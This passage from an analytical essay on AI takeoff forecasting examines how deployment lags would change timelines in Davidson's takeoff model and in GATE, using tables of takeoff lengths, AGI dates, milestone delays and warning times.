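Nobody appears to have run Davidson's model with different deployment lags, but he did calculate how long takeoff would last without any help from AI, which amounts to an infinite lag. He describes the simplest version of this calculation as the case in which developers use AI only for demonstrations. The figures below are for capability takeoff in his best-guess scenario, measured from when AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can perform all of them.

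| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation without AI automation | 8 years |
| Full simulation without AI automation | 12 years |
| Full simulation with AI automation | 5 years |

The full simulation is slower than the simple calculation because it includes more bottlenecks in research and investment. The last two rows differ only in whether AI does any work, so the gap between them, about seven years, is the most that any deployment lag could add to takeoff in this scenario.

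The seven-year limit on the delay holds only if demonstrations are enough to attract investors, as Davidson's run without automation assumes. If investors waited for revenue, a long lag could delay AI by more than that.

The worked example can also provide takeoff lengths for lags between zero and infinity. If people working without AI needed 15 years for all tasks instead of 12, going from 20% to 100% would take 12 years without AI and 4.8 years with it, almost exactly as in Davidson's simulation. Takeoff would then lengthen to 6.6 years with a lag of 15 months and to 8.6 years with a lag of three years and nine months. The first four years of lag would cause just over half of the maximum delay.

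Davidson's comparison with Bio Anchors gives a similar figure for the date of AGI. He estimates that help from AI systems weaker than AGI brings the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending on training runs by about two. Other changes delay it slightly. The table shows his 2023 results for three assumptions about how hard AGI is to train.

| Operations to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | Effective FLOP gap | Bio Anchors | Davidson's model |
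|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 orders of magnitude | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 orders of magnitude | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 orders of magnitude | 2062 | 2050 |

Davidson lists the shift in the last row as 8 years, but the two dates are 12 years apart, so one of the numbers must be wrong. In the middle row, removing all help from weaker AI would move AGI from 2044 to about 2050. The comparison isn't exact, because the Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, which Davidson assumes takes a tenth as much effective compute to train as AGI.

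The six-year shift is about as large as the shifts from changing some of Davidson's other assumptions. His best-guess date moves about five years earlier if AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer, and two to five years earlier with a more optimistic estimate of progress in algorithms. Those changes reflect ordinary disagreements about AI, but the six-year shift requires that nobody ever uses AI for anything that speeds up its development.

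### Where a lag would rank among the parameters

Davidson also tested which parameters matter most for takeoff speed. He moved each one from a value that makes takeoff slow to one that makes it fast, while holding the others fixed. In order of importance, they are:

1. the effective compute needed to train AGI
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how much faster research gets when the number of researchers doubles
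4. how much software improves in return for more research
5. how much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy
6. how much the tasks still done by people hold back research
7. how far AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer

The list doesn't include deployment lag because the model has no parameter for it, so its absence isn't evidence that lags are unimportant.

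Epoch AI, which programmed the model, calls this a superficial sensitivity analysis in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Schneider-Joseph argues in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that a parameter may matter a lot when the others have their default values and very little when they don't. He wanted Davidson to average over the other parameters and to test parameters in pairs.

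A lag would need this kind of test because the third, fifth and sixth parameters help determine how strongly AI speeds up research, and therefore how far a lag would push back the forecast date. In the worked example, the longest possible delay falls from 6 years to 2.1 years when the feedback gets weaker. A ranking based on one value for each of the other parameters could put the lag near the top or near the bottom, depending on the values chosen.

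I expect a realistic lag to affect capability dates much less than the first two parameters do. Davidson's median date moved by ten years when he made AGI easier to train, while even an infinite lag moves the date in his best-guess scenario by only about six years. The ranking would be quite different for the date when AI does most of the world's work, because the lag delays that date by its full length.

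### GATE with and without its additions

Potlogea and Ho ran GATE with its three optional additions switched on, which allows another comparison with the default settings. In this run, the research wedge was 10, which reduced the planner's research. The planner also gave a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lost a task to AI couldn't move to another.

| | Default settings | All three additions |
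|---|---|---|
| Growth before full automation | Over 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks | 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks |
| Growth around full automation | Explosive | Explosive |

The additions make a big difference halfway through. When growth reaches 12%, similar to the fastest that East Asian economies achieved in the 20th century, AI can already do more than in the default example.

Part of the effect comes from lower investment. The research wedge alone hardly changes AI investment in 2025. Adding the investors' doubts reduces it from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than companies actually spend.

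None of the additions is a deployment lag, which would change the results in a different way. The percentages in the table describe what AI can do. If this share rises by 10 percentage points a year and firms are two years behind, the growth that the default run shows at 30% would appear when AI could do 50%. The economy would still reach the same growth rate, but later.

If the lag also delayed chips and research, the share itself would rise more slowly. GATE has no setting for such a lag. According to *GATE*, the main control on the speed of automation is the FLOP gap, and users can also change the returns to research and the cost of adding chips. A user could slow automation to the pace a lag would produce, but output would still respond immediately to whatever AI could do.

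No published run of Davidson's model, GATE or the AI Futures Project's model appears to show how far the dates move when a deployment lag changes. The delay that the AI Futures Project added in August 2026 is the time needed to train a model, not to put it to use. Latham-Proença varies a deployment lag, but without feedback. METR's model might be the easiest to add such a lag to, because it has separate equations for research and automation, and a programmer could make the research equation depend on the share of tasks AI could do some months earlier.

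### The milestone matters as much as the lag

Two forecasters who agree about the lag can still disagree about how much it matters, because they are forecasting different milestones. The next table shows how many years the lag delays each milestone in the worked example, assuming the lag applies everywhere.

| Milestone | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 3 years | Lag of 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do 20% of tasks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
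| AI can do 60% of tasks | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| AI can do all tasks | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AI does 20% of tasks | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| AI does 60% of tasks | 1.7 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| AI does all tasks | 2.6 | 6.3 | 10.7 |

The first milestone hardly moves, because AI contributes little to progress before it can do 20% of tasks. Later capability milestones move further, since they depend on more years of help from AI. Each use milestone moves by as much as the matching capability milestone, plus the change in the lag.

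Growth of 30% a year is a milestone of economic use. In GATE's default run, where firms have no lag, it requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks, so the row for 60% is a reasonable proxy for the capability needed. A three-year lag delays 30% growth by four and a half years. It delays the date when AI can do all tasks by only 3.3 years, although that milestone is much harder to reach.

The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests measuring impact takeoff as the time world growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. A fixed lag lengthens this takeoff only if there is feedback. In the worked example, AI goes from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them in 3.8 years without a lag and 6.9 years with a three-year lag.

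More surprisingly, a longer lag shortens the time between two milestones when the first is about use and the second is about capability. For example, a government might not take AI seriously until AI does 20% of the work, and might then want to know how long it has before AI can do all of it. The table gives this warning time for the worked example.

| Lag | Warning time, lag everywhere | Warning time, AI research exempt |
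|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 1 year | 4.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 3 years | 3.9 years | 0.8 years |
| 6 years | 2.3 years | −2.2 years |

Davidson expects lags to shorten this kind of interval, and they do in the example when AI research is exempt from them. With a six-year lag, AI can do every task more than two years before firms use it for the first 20% of tasks.

If the lag also applies to research, a one-year lag makes the warning time slightly longer, because it delays full capability by more than it delays the first signs in the economy. With a three-year lag, the two delays are nearly equal, so the warning time barely changes. To estimate how much warning it will get, a government therefore needs separate estimates of the lag in AI laboratories and in the rest of the economy, because an average of the two could be badly misleading.
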